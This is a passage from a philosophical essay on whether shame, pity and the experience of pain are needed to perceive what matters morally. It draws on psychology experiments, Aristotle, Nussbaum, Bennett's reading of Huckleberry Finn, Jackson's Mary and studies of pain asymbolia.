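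In their first study, they asked American adults to imagine waiting tables at a bar where five waiters share their tips. The waiter needs change, so he puts a $50 note into the tip box and takes out $50 in smaller notes. In one version, nobody else is there. In another, two co-workers come in looking for a lost phone and might see him take the money. In the third, they stare straight at him as he takes it. Participants rated how much shame they would feel on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings were higher when the co-workers might have seen, and higher again when they stared, though the second increase was only marginally significant (p = .09). The study had 277 participants, but the statistics for this comparison imply that it used only 160 of them.

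The second study put 57 undergraduate women into groups of four to six. After getting to know each other, they worked at separate computers and earned tokens worth two cents each. Each woman could keep her tokens or put any number of them into a group account, which the researchers increased by at least half and divided equally. On average the women gave 67 per cent. The researchers falsely told each woman that everyone else had given everything. They then told some of the women, chosen at random, that nobody wanted to go on working with them, and showed them comments such as "I don't like being with people who won't help". They told the rest that everyone wanted to keep them.

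The women who thought the group had rejected them were more ashamed (r = 0.37, a moderate effect). How much a woman had given made no detectable difference to her shame. Among the 25 who had given everything, the 13 whom the group had supposedly rejected were more ashamed than the other 12. The effect was about as large (r = 0.33), but with so few women it was only marginally significant.

These results are good evidence that people can feel shame without having done anything wrong, but weaker evidence that wrongdoing makes no difference to shame. The players may not have thought it wrong to keep a few cents in a laboratory game, in which case the women who gave little had nothing to be ashamed of either. Some of those who gave everything may have wondered what else was wrong with them. And people who say they would feel "shame" at the tip box may mean embarrassment.

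The waiter's shame is little help to the view that people perceive their own wrongdoing through shame. A defender of the view might call his shame a false alarm, like fear of a rubber spider. Whether it is one depends on the formal object of shame, the property that makes it fitting. If that property is having acted badly, his shame is mistaken, and such mistakes seem easy to produce. If it is having lost other people's respect, his shame may be accurate, but it isn't about his conduct.

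However, people often think badly of someone for good reason. Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues (2016) argue in *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures* that people feel more shame about things that would make others think less of them. If those others are fair and well informed, shame will usually be a reasonable guide to real faults.

### Whose judgement matters?

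Cheshire Calhoun accepts that shame depends on other people's judgements and doesn't think this is a defect. *A Conditional Defense of Shame and Shame Punishment* quotes her view that moral criticism carries weight when it comes from "co-participants with us in some shared social practice of morality". The women in the second study had been cooperating with the people who seemed to reject them, so on Calhoun's account it makes sense for even the most generous of them to be ashamed. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a review of her essays says she recognises two moral ideals, getting it right and taking part in a shared scheme of cooperation. Shame seems to belong with the second. Through shame, a person may learn that the people she shares a moral life with have stopped trusting her, which matters morally but is different from learning that she did wrong.

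Deonna, Rodogno and Teroni (*In Defense of Shame*) reject the idea that shame is essentially social. On their account, a person is ashamed when she takes something about herself to show that she can't live up, even minimally, to a value she holds. This fits the father, who believes in respecting other people's privacy and is ashamed of reading the diary although nobody will ever know. It can also fit the waiter, if he values his reputation for honesty. But if reputation counts as one of a person's own values, people can fail by their own values without having done anything wrong. FitzGerald (*Defending Shame*) doubts that shame always involves values people hold autonomously.

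The new employee whose colleagues laughed at her accent may be ashamed of it. Her shame is a problem for all of these accounts, because each may explain it but none makes her accent a fault. She may despise her coworkers, so Williams can't easily say that she respects their reactions, though he could say that she imagines an observer she does respect, perhaps a teacher who used to correct her vowels. Calhoun can say that she works with these people and can't simply ignore them. Deonna and colleagues can say that she has come to value sounding like her coworkers.

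*The Moral Psychology of Shame* reports that some scholars think people use shame to oppress minorities and reinforce stigma, while others think a person without it is morally insensitive. Both views can be right. According to a review of *Naked* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, its author, Krista Thomason, argues that being liable to shame is part of respecting other people's points of view. Someone whom no criticism could shame would be hard to live with. But people with little power have to take more notice of how others see them, so they are likely to feel more shame for the same conduct. A person also can't tell from the feeling alone whether she is ashamed of a fault or of a harmless difference, because shame at an accent may feel just like shame at a cruel remark.

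### What shame contributes

Shame best supports the acquisition claim, that people need to have had feelings before they can perceive what matters morally. The experiments may even strengthen this support. A child who doesn't yet know that an imitation is mean has no standards of her own to learn it from, so she has to care what somebody else thinks before she can find out. The same sensitivity that makes an innocent waiter ashamed may therefore allow the girl to learn from her mother's face.

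Shame could also teach a girl to despise her own accent. Jimenez largely leaves this problem aside. According to the review of her book, she may be assuming, with Aristotle, that the learners live in a good society. A girl in a snobbish family can learn in the same way to see shabby clothes as base. She has acquired a habit of judging, but she hasn't learned to perceive anything, because shabby clothes aren't base. Not everyone has to learn through shame, either. The first girl might have learned from pity for her grandfather, or from anger when someone imitated her. The argument supports the weaker claim that people need some such feelings, and that shame is often one of them.

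The second of the four claims says that affect directs attention. Shame does this too, but not always to the right place. Williams points out that a person's attention is drawn to the victim by the victim's anger, but to himself by an observer's gaze. The girl could spend the rest of the afternoon worrying about what her mother thinks of her and never look at her grandfather.

It is harder to show that shame is *part* of perceiving that an act is base, because people recognise base acts by others without being ashamed. In Homer, people respond to someone who has done what shame should have prevented with *nemesis*, which ranges from shock and contempt to righteous anger. If the girl's brother later does the same imitation, she can see that it is mean and be angry with him.

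A defender could say that shame is needed only for seeing one's *own* conduct as base. The defender would then have to explain what the man who wrote the petty letter misses if he finds it a year later and calmly thinks that he is still like that. Aristotle's good older man is a problem too, because he sees that reading the diary would be base and leaves it shut, but feels no shame, since he has done nothing to be ashamed of. Aristotle does say that such a man would be ashamed *if* he did something base, so he still has the disposition to feel shame, and perhaps he needs it to see that reading the diary would be base.

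## Does pity reveal that another's suffering matters?

Pity concerns other people's misfortunes, whereas shame is mostly about oneself, so pity is more likely to be part of how people perceive that someone else needs help. Aristotle's word for it is *eleos*, which some philosophers translate as "compassion" because "pity" can sound condescending. Here the two words mean the same thing.

In *Rhetoric* II.8, Aristotle defines pity as a pain at an apparent evil, destructive or painful, that befalls someone who doesn't deserve it. The evil must also be one that the person feeling pity might expect to befall himself or someone close to him soon. Each part of this definition limits what pity could make anyone aware of.

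For Aristotle, we pity people only for serious evils. His examples include death, disease and hunger, but also having few friends, and good things that come too late, such as the Persian king's gifts to Diopeithes, which arrived after Diopeithes had died. The aching arms of the woman carrying shopping bags on the subway probably aren't serious enough, so if Joan feels something for her, Aristotle might not call it pity.

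The misfortune also has to seem undeserved. Aristotle says that someone who thinks nobody is good will pity nobody, because he thinks everyone deserves to suffer. In II.9 he pairs pity with indignation, a pain at undeserved good fortune, and says that both come from the same good character, since whatever is undeserved is unjust. So for him, pity responds to injustice as well as to suffering. A prison guard who thinks a burglar deserves whatever he gets won't pity him for an untreated toothache, though it hurts as much as anyone else's. Pity can't correct the guard's opinion of what the burglar deserves, because he would have to change that opinion before he could feel pity.

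The last part of the definition limits who can feel pity. Aristotle thinks people who have lost everything don't feel it, because they expect nothing worse, and neither do people who think themselves immensely fortunate. Panic-stricken people are too absorbed in their own troubles. We pity people more when they resemble us in age, character or social standing, but not when they are too close to us. Amasis, a king of Egypt, reportedly didn't weep when he saw his son led away to die, but wept when he saw a friend begging. His son's death was terrible to him rather than pitiful. A landlord who can't imagine being poor may feel nothing when he evicts a tenant, even though the eviction is just as bad for her.

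### Nussbaum on compassion

In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Martha Nussbaum keeps the first two parts of Aristotle's definition and replaces the last. On her analysis, a woman who feels compassion for a flood victim judges that his misfortune is serious and that he didn't bring it on himself, or at least that it is out of proportion to his fault. The woman also judges that his good is one of her own ends, something she wants to promote for its own sake. Nussbaum thinks remembering their own vulnerability often helps people feel compassion but isn't necessary. Both the landlord and a god whom nothing could harm might still feel it.

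Nussbaum's third condition seems to raise a problem. If the victim's good has to be among the woman's ends before she can feel compassion for him, compassion can't reveal to her that he matters. Nussbaum holds that emotions *are* judgements of value, so she can reply that the woman doesn't have to value the victim's good beforehand. The woman may start to count him among her ends in feeling compassion for him, perhaps when she sees him on the news looking for his dog.

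This makes compassion a way of recognising that someone matters, but it doesn't establish the constitutive claim, which is about affect. Nussbaum doesn't think that any particular bodily feeling is essential to an emotion. On her theory, we recognise that someone matters through the judgement, so the claim that the *pain* of compassion is part of the recognition needs another argument.

### How pity could present a reason

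Suppose a hotel guest hears a man groaning with a kidney stone in the next room. If the groaning annoys the guest, it seems to him a reason to leave, and his unpleasant feeling will go away if he moves to a quieter room. If he pities the man, he is pained by the man's suffering, which seems to him a reason to help. He wants the man to get better, and moving to a quieter room wouldn't achieve that.

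Pity could therefore involve more than noticing that someone is suffering. The guest might notice this while he is annoyed or merely curious about what is wrong. When he pities the man, the suffering strikes him as a reason to do something, and he doesn't have to infer this from a principle about sick neighbours. The unpleasantness of pity also seems to matter, because being pained by someone's suffering is very close to taking it to be bad.

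A reactive theorist will say instead that the guest first sees that the man's suffering calls for help, and pities him for that reason. The example fits both descriptions. A case in which someone perceives the suffering accurately but feels no pity would help us choose between them.

### The unmoved torturer

Torturers often have to perceive suffering accurately. An interrogator who wants a confession needs to know how much pain his prisoner is in, what the prisoner dreads most, and whether he is about to faint. *Seduced Into Caring* (Clifton, 2013) argues that people need compassion to identify others' interests and give them their proper weight. But the interrogator can identify the prisoner's interests very well without giving them any weight.

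A defender of the constitutive claim will say that the interrogator doesn't see the prisoner's pain as a reason to stop. This has to mean more than that he lacks pity. Suppose the prisoner confesses, so there is no longer any point in hurting him. Someone who saw his pain as a reason to stop would loosen the straps at once. The interrogator sees no reason to hurry, and may finish his coffee first. His behavior shows what he fails to see, and we can describe that failure without mentioning his feelings.

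However, this doesn't show that he fails to see it *because* he lacks pity. He may lack pity because he doesn't see the prisoner's pain as a reason for anything, as a reactive theorist would say. Or he may not care, even though he sees that the pain is a reason to stop. The coffee makes this second explanation less likely, but people sometimes put off what they know they have a reason to do.

Another interrogator might feel nothing and still loosen the straps immediately because he believes that pointless pain is wrong. If he has to infer what to do from that principle, he isn't a counterexample. He would be one if he saw the prisoner's pain as a reason to stop without inferring it, much as the calm paramedic sees the injuries at a crash as a reason to act. A sadist wants the prisoner to be in pain because it is bad for the prisoner. He understands that it is bad for the prisoner but takes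 this as a reason to continue, so understanding that something is bad for another person isn't enough for seeing it as a reason to help him.

### Huckleberry Finn

A person's pity sometimes conflicts with his moral beliefs. The best-known example in philosophy comes from *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974). In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him, because he believes that Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who has never done Huck any harm. He is shocked to hear that Jim plans to buy his wife and children out of slavery, or to steal the children if their owner won't sell.

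Huck decides to turn Jim in and sets off for the shore in a canoe. Jim calls out that Huck is his only friend. Huck feels sick but keeps paddling. Then two men looking for runaway slaves ask him whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels bad because he believes he has done wrong.

Bennett uses "sympathy" for every kind of fellow-feeling, including pity, and insists that it is "just a feeling", not a moral judgement. He points out that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. Huck thinks about Miss Watson, property, and what he could have done to prevent the escape. He never thinks that friendship gives Jim a claim on him, or that nobody can own a person. Huck follows his sympathy only because he is too weak to do what he thinks is right.

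If Bennett is right about this, Huck's case is a poor example of pity revealing that someone matters. His sympathy would stop him from betraying Jim much as a stammer might, without showing him any reason not to betray him.

Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, thinks that Bennett has misread the episode and that Huck's feeling for Jim already seems moral to Huck. When Twain read the scene aloud on a tour in 1895, he added a line in which Huck "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Holton concludes that Huck is confused about what is right and isn't acting against a settled belief. He suggests that sympathy produces moral beliefs in much the same way that seeing a tree normally makes people believe, immediately and involuntarily, that it is there. People can override these moral beliefs, but the conflict remains, just as two equal lines in an optical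 illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

Holton also quotes one of Twain's own memories. When he was ten, Twain saw a white man throw a lump of iron ore at an enslaved man for doing something awkwardly. The enslaved man died within an hour. Twain thought the killer had been within his rights, yet the killing seemed "a pitiful thing and somehow wrong" for reasons he couldn't have explained.

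This case is better evidence than the novel because it happened to a real child, though he wrote it down about fifty years later. The killing was permissible under the boy's principles, so he can't have inferred from them that it was wrong. But nobody in the village approved of the killing, and he may have picked up their disapproval. It is also unclear whether pity made the killing seem wrong to him or he pitied the man because he already had some sense that it was wrong.

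In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) argues that a careful reading of the whole novel, especially its final part, doesn't support the lesson Bennett draws. There Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer, who callously makes Jim's life harder for the sake of an adventure. If Huck's sympathy had shown him that Jim's suffering matters, he seems to have forgotten it quickly. But people do forget such things, so Huck's behaviour doesn't prove that he never saw it.

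### Sympathy as a check on principles

After the episode on the raft, Huck gives up on morality and decides to do whatever comes handiest. Bennett thinks Huck should have revised his principles instead. He recommends checking principles against one's sympathies and giving up any principle that conflicts intolerably with them. He thinks something like this happened to Wilfred Owen, who entered the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and came to reject the idea that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Owen's poem about that idea describes watching a man choke in a gas attack.

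However, Bennett doesn't think we should always act on sympathy. A mother may have to hand her screaming child to a doctor, although her sympathy pulls her the other way. Bennett also thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that someone horrified by particular incidents in it should not have become a pacifist because of them. Good principles help people through periods when they are too angry or depressed to feel much for others.

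This seems sensible, but it fits awkwardly with Bennett's claim that sympathy is just a feeling. If Huck's sympathy, like a headache, gives him no information about what he ought to do, it is hard to see why he should revise his principles when they conflict with it. Bennett says his own morality would improve if it changed in ways he would later be glad of, but people who harden themselves may be glad of that too. Sympathy can serve as a check on principles only if it is sometimes right about something, as it would be if it presented Jim's situation as a reason to help him.

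Bennett's other examples show how principles can affect pity. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, wrote that the saints in heaven will see the damned in torment and feel no pity, because they will know that God has none. Edwards also thought that the damned deserve their punishment, which makes his view an extreme case of the weakness in Aristotle's definition. Once he is convinced that people deserve to suffer for ever, seeing them suffer can't arouse the pity that might have made him doubt that they deserve it.

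Bennett thinks that Heinrich Himmler, who organised the murder of millions of Jews, felt sympathy for his victims but overrode it. He takes Himmler's stomach pains as a sign of this conflict. Holton disagrees. In the same speech that Bennett quotes, Himmler told SS officers to be decent only to people of their own blood, and called it a crime to worry about the others. His stomach pains also began by 1928, long before the killings. If Holton is right, Himmler is close to the unmoved torturer, except that feeling pity was against his principles.

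### The charge of bias

The Stoics held that only vice is truly bad, so someone pained by another person's poverty or illness has mistaken it for an evil. In *On Mercy*, the Roman Stoic Seneca adds an objection that doesn't depend on this theory. He says that people who feel pity look at a person's plight and ignore its cause, so the tears of the worst criminals would move some people to free them. His wise man shelters exiles and helps shipwrecked sailors, but stays calm. Aristotle says that people pity only those who seem not to deserve their suffering, but Seneca's objection still holds if tears can make a guilty man seem innocent.

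Kant thought that if someone shares the pain of a friend they can't help, the only result is that two people suffer. But in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he tells people not to avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons, because sympathy can get them to do what the thought of duty alone might not. So Kant sees sympathy as a useful motive, but not as the way people know what they ought to do.

The psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Against Empathy* (2016), compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out a few people and leaves the rest in the dark. In an experiment he describes, imagining the feelings of a seriously ill girl called Sheri Summers made people more willing to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed treatment more. By empathy Bloom means feeling what one thinks another person feels. Pity is different, since a woman can pity her father for his dementia while he is cheerful.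 Bloom prefers what he calls compassion, or caring about people without sharing their pain. If compassion is itself a feeling, his view still leaves a place for affect.

### One girl or millions

In 1987, people gave over $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas. Many psychologists believe that an identified victim moves people more than statistics about a large number of victims.

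Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested ways of correcting this in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics, for example that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi. In the first experiment, which had 121 participants, people gave an average of $2.83 when the letter described Rokia and $1.17 when it gave statistics.

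Half the participants had first read a short lesson saying that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They gave $1.36 after reading about Rokia and $1.26 after reading the statistics. The lesson narrowed the gap, but only by reducing what people gave for Rokia. In another experiment, people gave $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 after the statistics alone, and $1.43 for Rokia when her letter included the statistics.

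Small and colleagues think that deliberate thought weakens people's sympathy for one victim without creating any for larger numbers of victims. But in the first experiment, people who read about Rokia didn't report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics. Feelings correlated more closely with donations among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39), though this is only suggestive.

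The effect is now in doubt. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a page in a register of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, a large study by Maier and colleagues (2024), and classes it as failed. Maier and colleagues found no sign that people favour an identified victim. They estimated that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in donations, with a confidence interval reaching only 0.3 per cent. They asked about hypothetical donations, so they didn't repeat the original conditions exactly. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) also reports no difference between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many, though it notes that its appeals may have differed from earlier ones.

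Critics of pity therefore shouldn't rely on the Rokia case. They can still cite the experiment with Sheri Summers and Aristotle's observation that people pity those who are near and similar to them. Donations are also an awkward measure of how much people think suffering matters. A dollar may buy the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or three million are, so someone who gives the same amount in both cases needn't have overlooked anything.

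### Educating pity

Defenders of pity can reply that its bias is a reason to educate it rather than abandon it, just as short-sightedness is a reason to correct someone's vision rather than have them stop looking. Clifton thinks that reading novels and watching films can help with this. People are naturally poor at working out what others think and feel, and mistakes in real life can be harmful. A reader who misjudges a character can go back and find out why, without having hurt anyone. Clifton compares this to training in a gym before a game.

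This reply assumes that pity will change as people learn more. A prison guard who learns that a burglar stole to feed his children may start to feel sorry for him. But better understanding isn't enough by itself to produce pity. A landlord may know all about his tenant's debts and still feel nothing, and an interrogator can understand his prisoner without pitying him.

The reply also assumes that people can tell well-educated pity from badly educated pity. Edwards would say that the saints' feelings are perfectly educated. A critic might answer him with the principle that everyone's suffering matters. But someone who already knows this principle could apply it directly and stay calm, as Seneca recommends. So a defender of pity needs to show that pity helps people know or apply the principle. Perhaps someone who had never pitied anybody wouldn't understand why suffering should count at all,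 which would support the claim that people need emotions to acquire moral perception.

Bennett suggests that principles can embody a person's "broadest and keenest sympathies". Relying on such principles may be the best way to respond to suffering on a large scale, since nobody can feel three million times as sorry for three million children as for one. A woman who pities Rokia may perceive, perhaps through her pity, that Rokia's hunger is a reason to help. She may then conclude that the hunger of a child she has never heard of is no less of a reason, but she infers this rather than perceiving it.

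## Must one have felt pain to grasp what is bad about it?

Nearly everyone who pities a man with a kidney stone has been in pain at some time. That experience seems to be how they know what is bad about his condition, and some philosophers doubt that anyone could fully know it otherwise. If these philosophers are right, people must have had at least one kind of unpleasant feeling to understand something that matters morally, though they need not be having it now.

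### Mary burns her hand

In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who lives in a black-and-white room and learns there every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Then she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* sets out the argument, Mary knew all of the physical truth and still had something to learn, so the physical truth isn't the whole truth.

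Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, asks a similar question about someone who has never been in pain. Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, discusses his argument and imagines a Mary born with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition that leaves her unable to feel bodily pain. Mary works out a cure, takes it, and then badly burns her hand. She already knew which nerves would fire and that people with burns scream, but now she learns what a burn feels like. On Kahane's view, she also learns why pain is bad and why she shouldn't inflict it on others. He calls this the normative knowledge argument, because it concerns what is good or bad and what people have reason to do.

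Kahane aims the argument at internalists about practical reason, who think that what someone has reason to do depends on what she wants, or would want if she thought clearly. Before the accident, Mary could predict that she would want a burn to stop, because everyone does. So an internalist can say she already knew she would have a reason to stop it. Yet only the burn seems to show her why anyone would be right to want that. The internalist might answer that she has merely discovered how strong the desire is. But a smoker's craving can be just as strong, and he may wish he didn't have it, whereas Mary's desire to get her hand off the stove doesn't strike her as a craving she happens to have.

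Mørch thinks that Mary also learns why people in fact try to avoid pain, which has nothing to do with value. To show this, Mørch imagines Maya, who has never been in pain and doesn't know that people avoid it. When Maya steps on a nail, Mørch thinks, she could predict at once, from this experience alone, that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling unless they have some reason not to. Someone who doubts that there are facts about value could therefore say that perhaps Mary has learned why people hate pain, and mistakes this for learning that pain is bad.

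### Has she learned a new fact?

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied to Jackson that Mary learns no new fact when she sees red. She gains abilities, such as recognising, remembering and imagining red things. Brian Loar and David Papineau replied that she does learn something, but that it is a fact she already knew, in a new form. Someone who has studied a map of a town may stand in its main square and think "so this is the square" without discovering anything the map left out. Jackson himself changed his mind, and in *Postscript on Qualia* he no longer sees a reason to think that Mary learns something new about how things are.

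Both replies also apply to pain, and Mørch thinks they may work better against Kahane's claim about value than against her own claim about avoidance. Someone who thinks that moral judgements express attitudes could say that the burn gives Mary a new ability to condemn pain, because she can now express her own attitude when she says "pain is bad" instead of repeating it as people repeat a restaurant review they have read.

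These replies matter a good deal to defenders of physicalism, but less to whether people must have felt pain to grasp what is bad about it. Mary may have needed the burn to think of pain in this way, whether or not she learned a new fact from it.

In *Metaethical Experientialism*, Lee argues that anyone who knows what extreme pain is like is in a position to know that it is bad. This contradicts the popular principle that no ethical conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises. Lee invites doubters to heat a skillet for three minutes, press a hand against it, and ask whether anyone could know exactly what that is like without being in a position to know that it is bad.

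Lee describes a "hedonic invert", a man whose pains hurt as much as anyone else's but who concludes from how they feel that they are good. Some philosophers think that a perfectly rational person could believe that killing for fun is permissible. Lee knows of nobody who has said that the invert could be perfectly rational, and suggests this is because he already has the knowledge that shows his belief to be false. This seems a fair explanation, though perhaps people just can't imagine the invert clearly. Anyone who tries is likely to picture a man who secretly enjoys the pain, and it wouldn't hurt such a man as much as it hurts other people.

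Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, criticises the idea that people have special, direct access to the badness of pain. If the badness is something over and above the pain, he argues, the usual puzzle about how anyone could know about it remains. Lee can answer that nobody can conceive of that exact feeling without the badness, but this only restates what Carlsmith wants explained, which is how people can learn of the badness by feeling the pain.

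Even if Lee is right, the argument mainly shows that feeling pain is enough to know that it is bad, which leaves open whether one must feel pain to know this. Lee does say that someone who thought of pain only as whatever state injuries cause and people try to escape arguably couldn't work out that it is bad. But Mary's colleagues could tell her. Most people know that ricin is deadly because someone reliable said so, and there is no obvious reason why Mary couldn't learn that pain is bad in the same way.

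### Pain that doesn't hurt

A few people with brain damage, usually around a region called the insula, say that they feel pain but don't mind it. Doctors call this pain asymbolia. Patients pricked with a pin may report pain and then smile or laugh. If this really is pain, then Mary could feel pain for the first time and learn nothing about its badness.

Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong in these patients. Nikola Grahek held that ordinary pain seems simple but has two parts, a sensation and its unpleasantness, and that asymbolic patients have only the sensation. The opposite also seems to happen. Kahane, in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, mentions a patient with a different brain lesion who had a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. He wanted to avoid it but couldn't describe it any further. On Grahek's reading, pain is bad because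 it is unpleasant, and the sensation by itself is harmless.

In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein argues that Grahek has misdescribed the patients, and that they have lost a general capacity to care about the integrity of their bodies. This would explain why they often ignore other threats too, such as someone pretending to hit them. If Klein is right, the patient's pain may be normal even though he no longer cares about his body. The pain might still be bad for him, just as losing his savings would be even if he didn't care. Or pain might be bad only for people who care about their bodies, in which case Mary learns that her burn is bad partly because she already cared about her hand.

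David Bain combines the two readings. He agrees with Klein that the patients can't care about their bodies, but thinks that, as a result, their pains no longer present the state of the body as bad, as ordinary pains do. Bain thinks the unpleasantness of pain consists in presenting the body this way, so the patients' pains don't hurt. His view would help defend the constitutive claim, because it would make an unpleasant feeling a way of being aware that something is bad, much as Aristotle's remark in *On the Soul* suggests.

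However, on Bain's account, what seems bad to someone in pain is the state of her body. A woman who takes aspirin for a headache usually knows that nothing is wrong with her head. She wants to get rid of the headache itself. Lee imagines someone whom a demon has made hallucinate all his life. The red tomato he thought he saw was never there, but nobody would tell him that nothing bad really happened whenever he was in pain. So a pain might misrepresent the body and still be bad. To see what is wrong with hurting people, Mary has to understand the badness of the pain itself, and Bain's account of asymbolia doesn't explain how she does.

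Some philosophers doubt that asymbolic patients feel pain at all. Duval and Klein (2025) find Trevor Griffith and Adrian Kind's reasons for this doubt relatively weak, but think we must decide how to classify the condition before we can settle the question. Klein and Duval (2023), in *Is pain asymbolia a deficit or a syndrome?*, describe an old disagreement over whether asymbolia is one specific deficit or part of a broader disorder. If it is part of a broader disorder, the brain damage changes too much at once to show what one feeling contributes, as in the case of S.M., the woman who wanted to touch the dangerous snakes.

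### Is pain bad because people dislike it?

Patients who don't mind their pain have persuaded many philosophers that pain is bad only because people dislike it. Kahane thinks these philosophers infer too quickly that its badness depends on what people happen to want. He is prepared to accept that the sensation of pain is bad only when someone dislikes it, but he points out that this dislike is itself something people feel. On his view, the bad thing is suffering, which consists of both having the sensation and disliking it, and it is bad because of how it feels.

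To test this, Kahane asks whether a person could have exactly the same total experience as someone in agony and yet enjoy it. He can't make sense of the idea. Lobotomy patients don't show that it is possible, since there is no reason to think that their total experience is the same as that of people who suffer. Kahane seems right, and if he is, Mary needed the dislike as much as the sensation, and a first pain that she didn't mind would have taught her very little.

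Pains that people enjoy are harder to deal with. A runner may welcome the burning in her legs, and some people enjoy the burn of a hot curry. Bradford (2020), in *The badness of pain*, proposes that an unpleasant feeling is bad because of how it feels, but that a person's attitude toward it can cancel its badness. On this view, someone who knows exactly how the runner's legs feel might still not know whether the feeling is bad for her. They would also have to know her attitude toward it, which they might learn by asking her.

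### People who have never felt pain

Some real people have the imaginary Mary's condition, congenital insensitivity to pain. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied people with it in 2006 and again in 2009. The condition is so rare that each study included only about a dozen.

In 2006 the researchers asked the patients to judge how much pain other people were in. When the patients heard descriptions of painful events, their ratings were much like those of people who feel pain normally. They were also about as likely to see pain in someone's face. But when they watched video clips of injuries in which the victim showed no reaction, they gave lower ratings on average, their ratings varied more from one patient to another, and the clips upset them less.

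Among patients who could not feel pain, those with more emotional empathy, meaning a tendency to share other people's feelings, rated others' pain higher, both from faces and from injuries. Danziger and colleagues found no such connection among people who could feel pain. This suggests that people who can't draw on their own experience of pain may rely on empathy instead, which would fit the view that feelings help people notice what matters. The evidence is tentative because there were so few patients. Those with more empathy may also have spent more time watching others and asking about their injuries.

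In the 2009 study, the patients observed other people's pain while in a brain scanner. *Walking a fine line* reports that observing pain activated the anterior mid-cingulate cortex and the anterior insula in both patients and controls. These regions are also active when people are in pain themselves, so researchers often take activity there as a sign that someone is sharing another person's pain. But the patients can't have been replaying pains of their own. Either they felt some other kind of distress, or these regions do something that doesn't involve feeling pain.

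The studies show that people who have never felt pain can usually recognise it. They don't show whether these patients know less than other people about why pain is bad, because nobody asked them. The patients are also not quite like Mary, since someone who can't feel a burn may still have been sick, frightened or heartbroken. If Grahek is right that pain is bad because it is unpleasant, such a person may have learned what is bad about it from other unpleasant experiences, such as vomiting.

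### Dulling one's own pain

Other researchers have temporarily reduced people's pain and measured how they respond to pain in others. In 2016 Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way reported two double-blind experiments comparing paracetamol with a placebo, one with 80 students and the other with 114. The tasks included reading about people who were injured or grieving and thinking about another participant hearing painfully loud blasts of noise. According to Tully and Petrinovic's summary, *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* (2016), the drug reduced empathy for both physical and social pain. The students who had taken it also found the noise less unpleasant when they heard it themselves.

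Paracetamol may dull people's feelings in general. In Mischkowski, Crocker and Way's *A Social Analgesic?* (2019), participants who took 1,000 milligrams felt less pleasure when they read about good things happening to others, but the drug had no significant effect on how good they thought those events were for the people concerned. They seem to have felt less while judging much the same. This is a problem for the view that the feeling was part of how they recognised the other person's good fortune, although a single dose leaves plenty of feeling intact.

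In 2015 Markus Rütgen and colleagues reported a brain-scanning experiment with 102 people, some of whom took a placebo they believed to be a painkiller. Those for whom it worked felt less pain from electric shocks and also reported less empathy when someone else received them. In a further experiment with 50 people, naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids, removed both effects.

Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, say that placebo studies have consistently found lower ratings for both first-hand and empathic pain, but that the reason remains hard to explain. Some results fit this pattern less well. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, compared 45 people who had a pain-reducing placebo with 45 who didn't.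 The placebo group made less physical effort to spare another person pain, and chose to help less often when they could only help a little, but the two groups didn't differ in empathy. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, used a placebo to reduce pain in people's right hands and showed them pictures of hands in painful situations. Their empathy was no lower for right hands than for left ones. If people do draw on their own pain to understand someone else's, they may draw on how unpleasant it is rather than on where it hurts.

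The shock experiment could also be explained without empathy, since someone who has just found a shock mild has some reason to infer that it is mild for the person next to them. Everyone in these experiments had felt pain before, so the results are not evidence either way on whether someone who never had could understand what is bad about it.

### What Mary could know before the burn

Mary doesn't need to have felt pain to recognise it. Danziger's patients could recognise it, at least when they could see a face, and Mary could learn by study which injuries hurt most. She would make more mistakes with unfamiliar injuries if the victim kept quiet.

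Mary could also learn *that* pain is bad from what people told her and from seeing that nearly everyone in pain wants it to stop. This wouldn't be proof, since people also try hard to avoid hearing how a film ends, but it would be good enough for many purposes. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light is red from its position, and he stops as reliably as anyone else. Similarly, Mary might be right every time she insists on anaesthetics for her patients.

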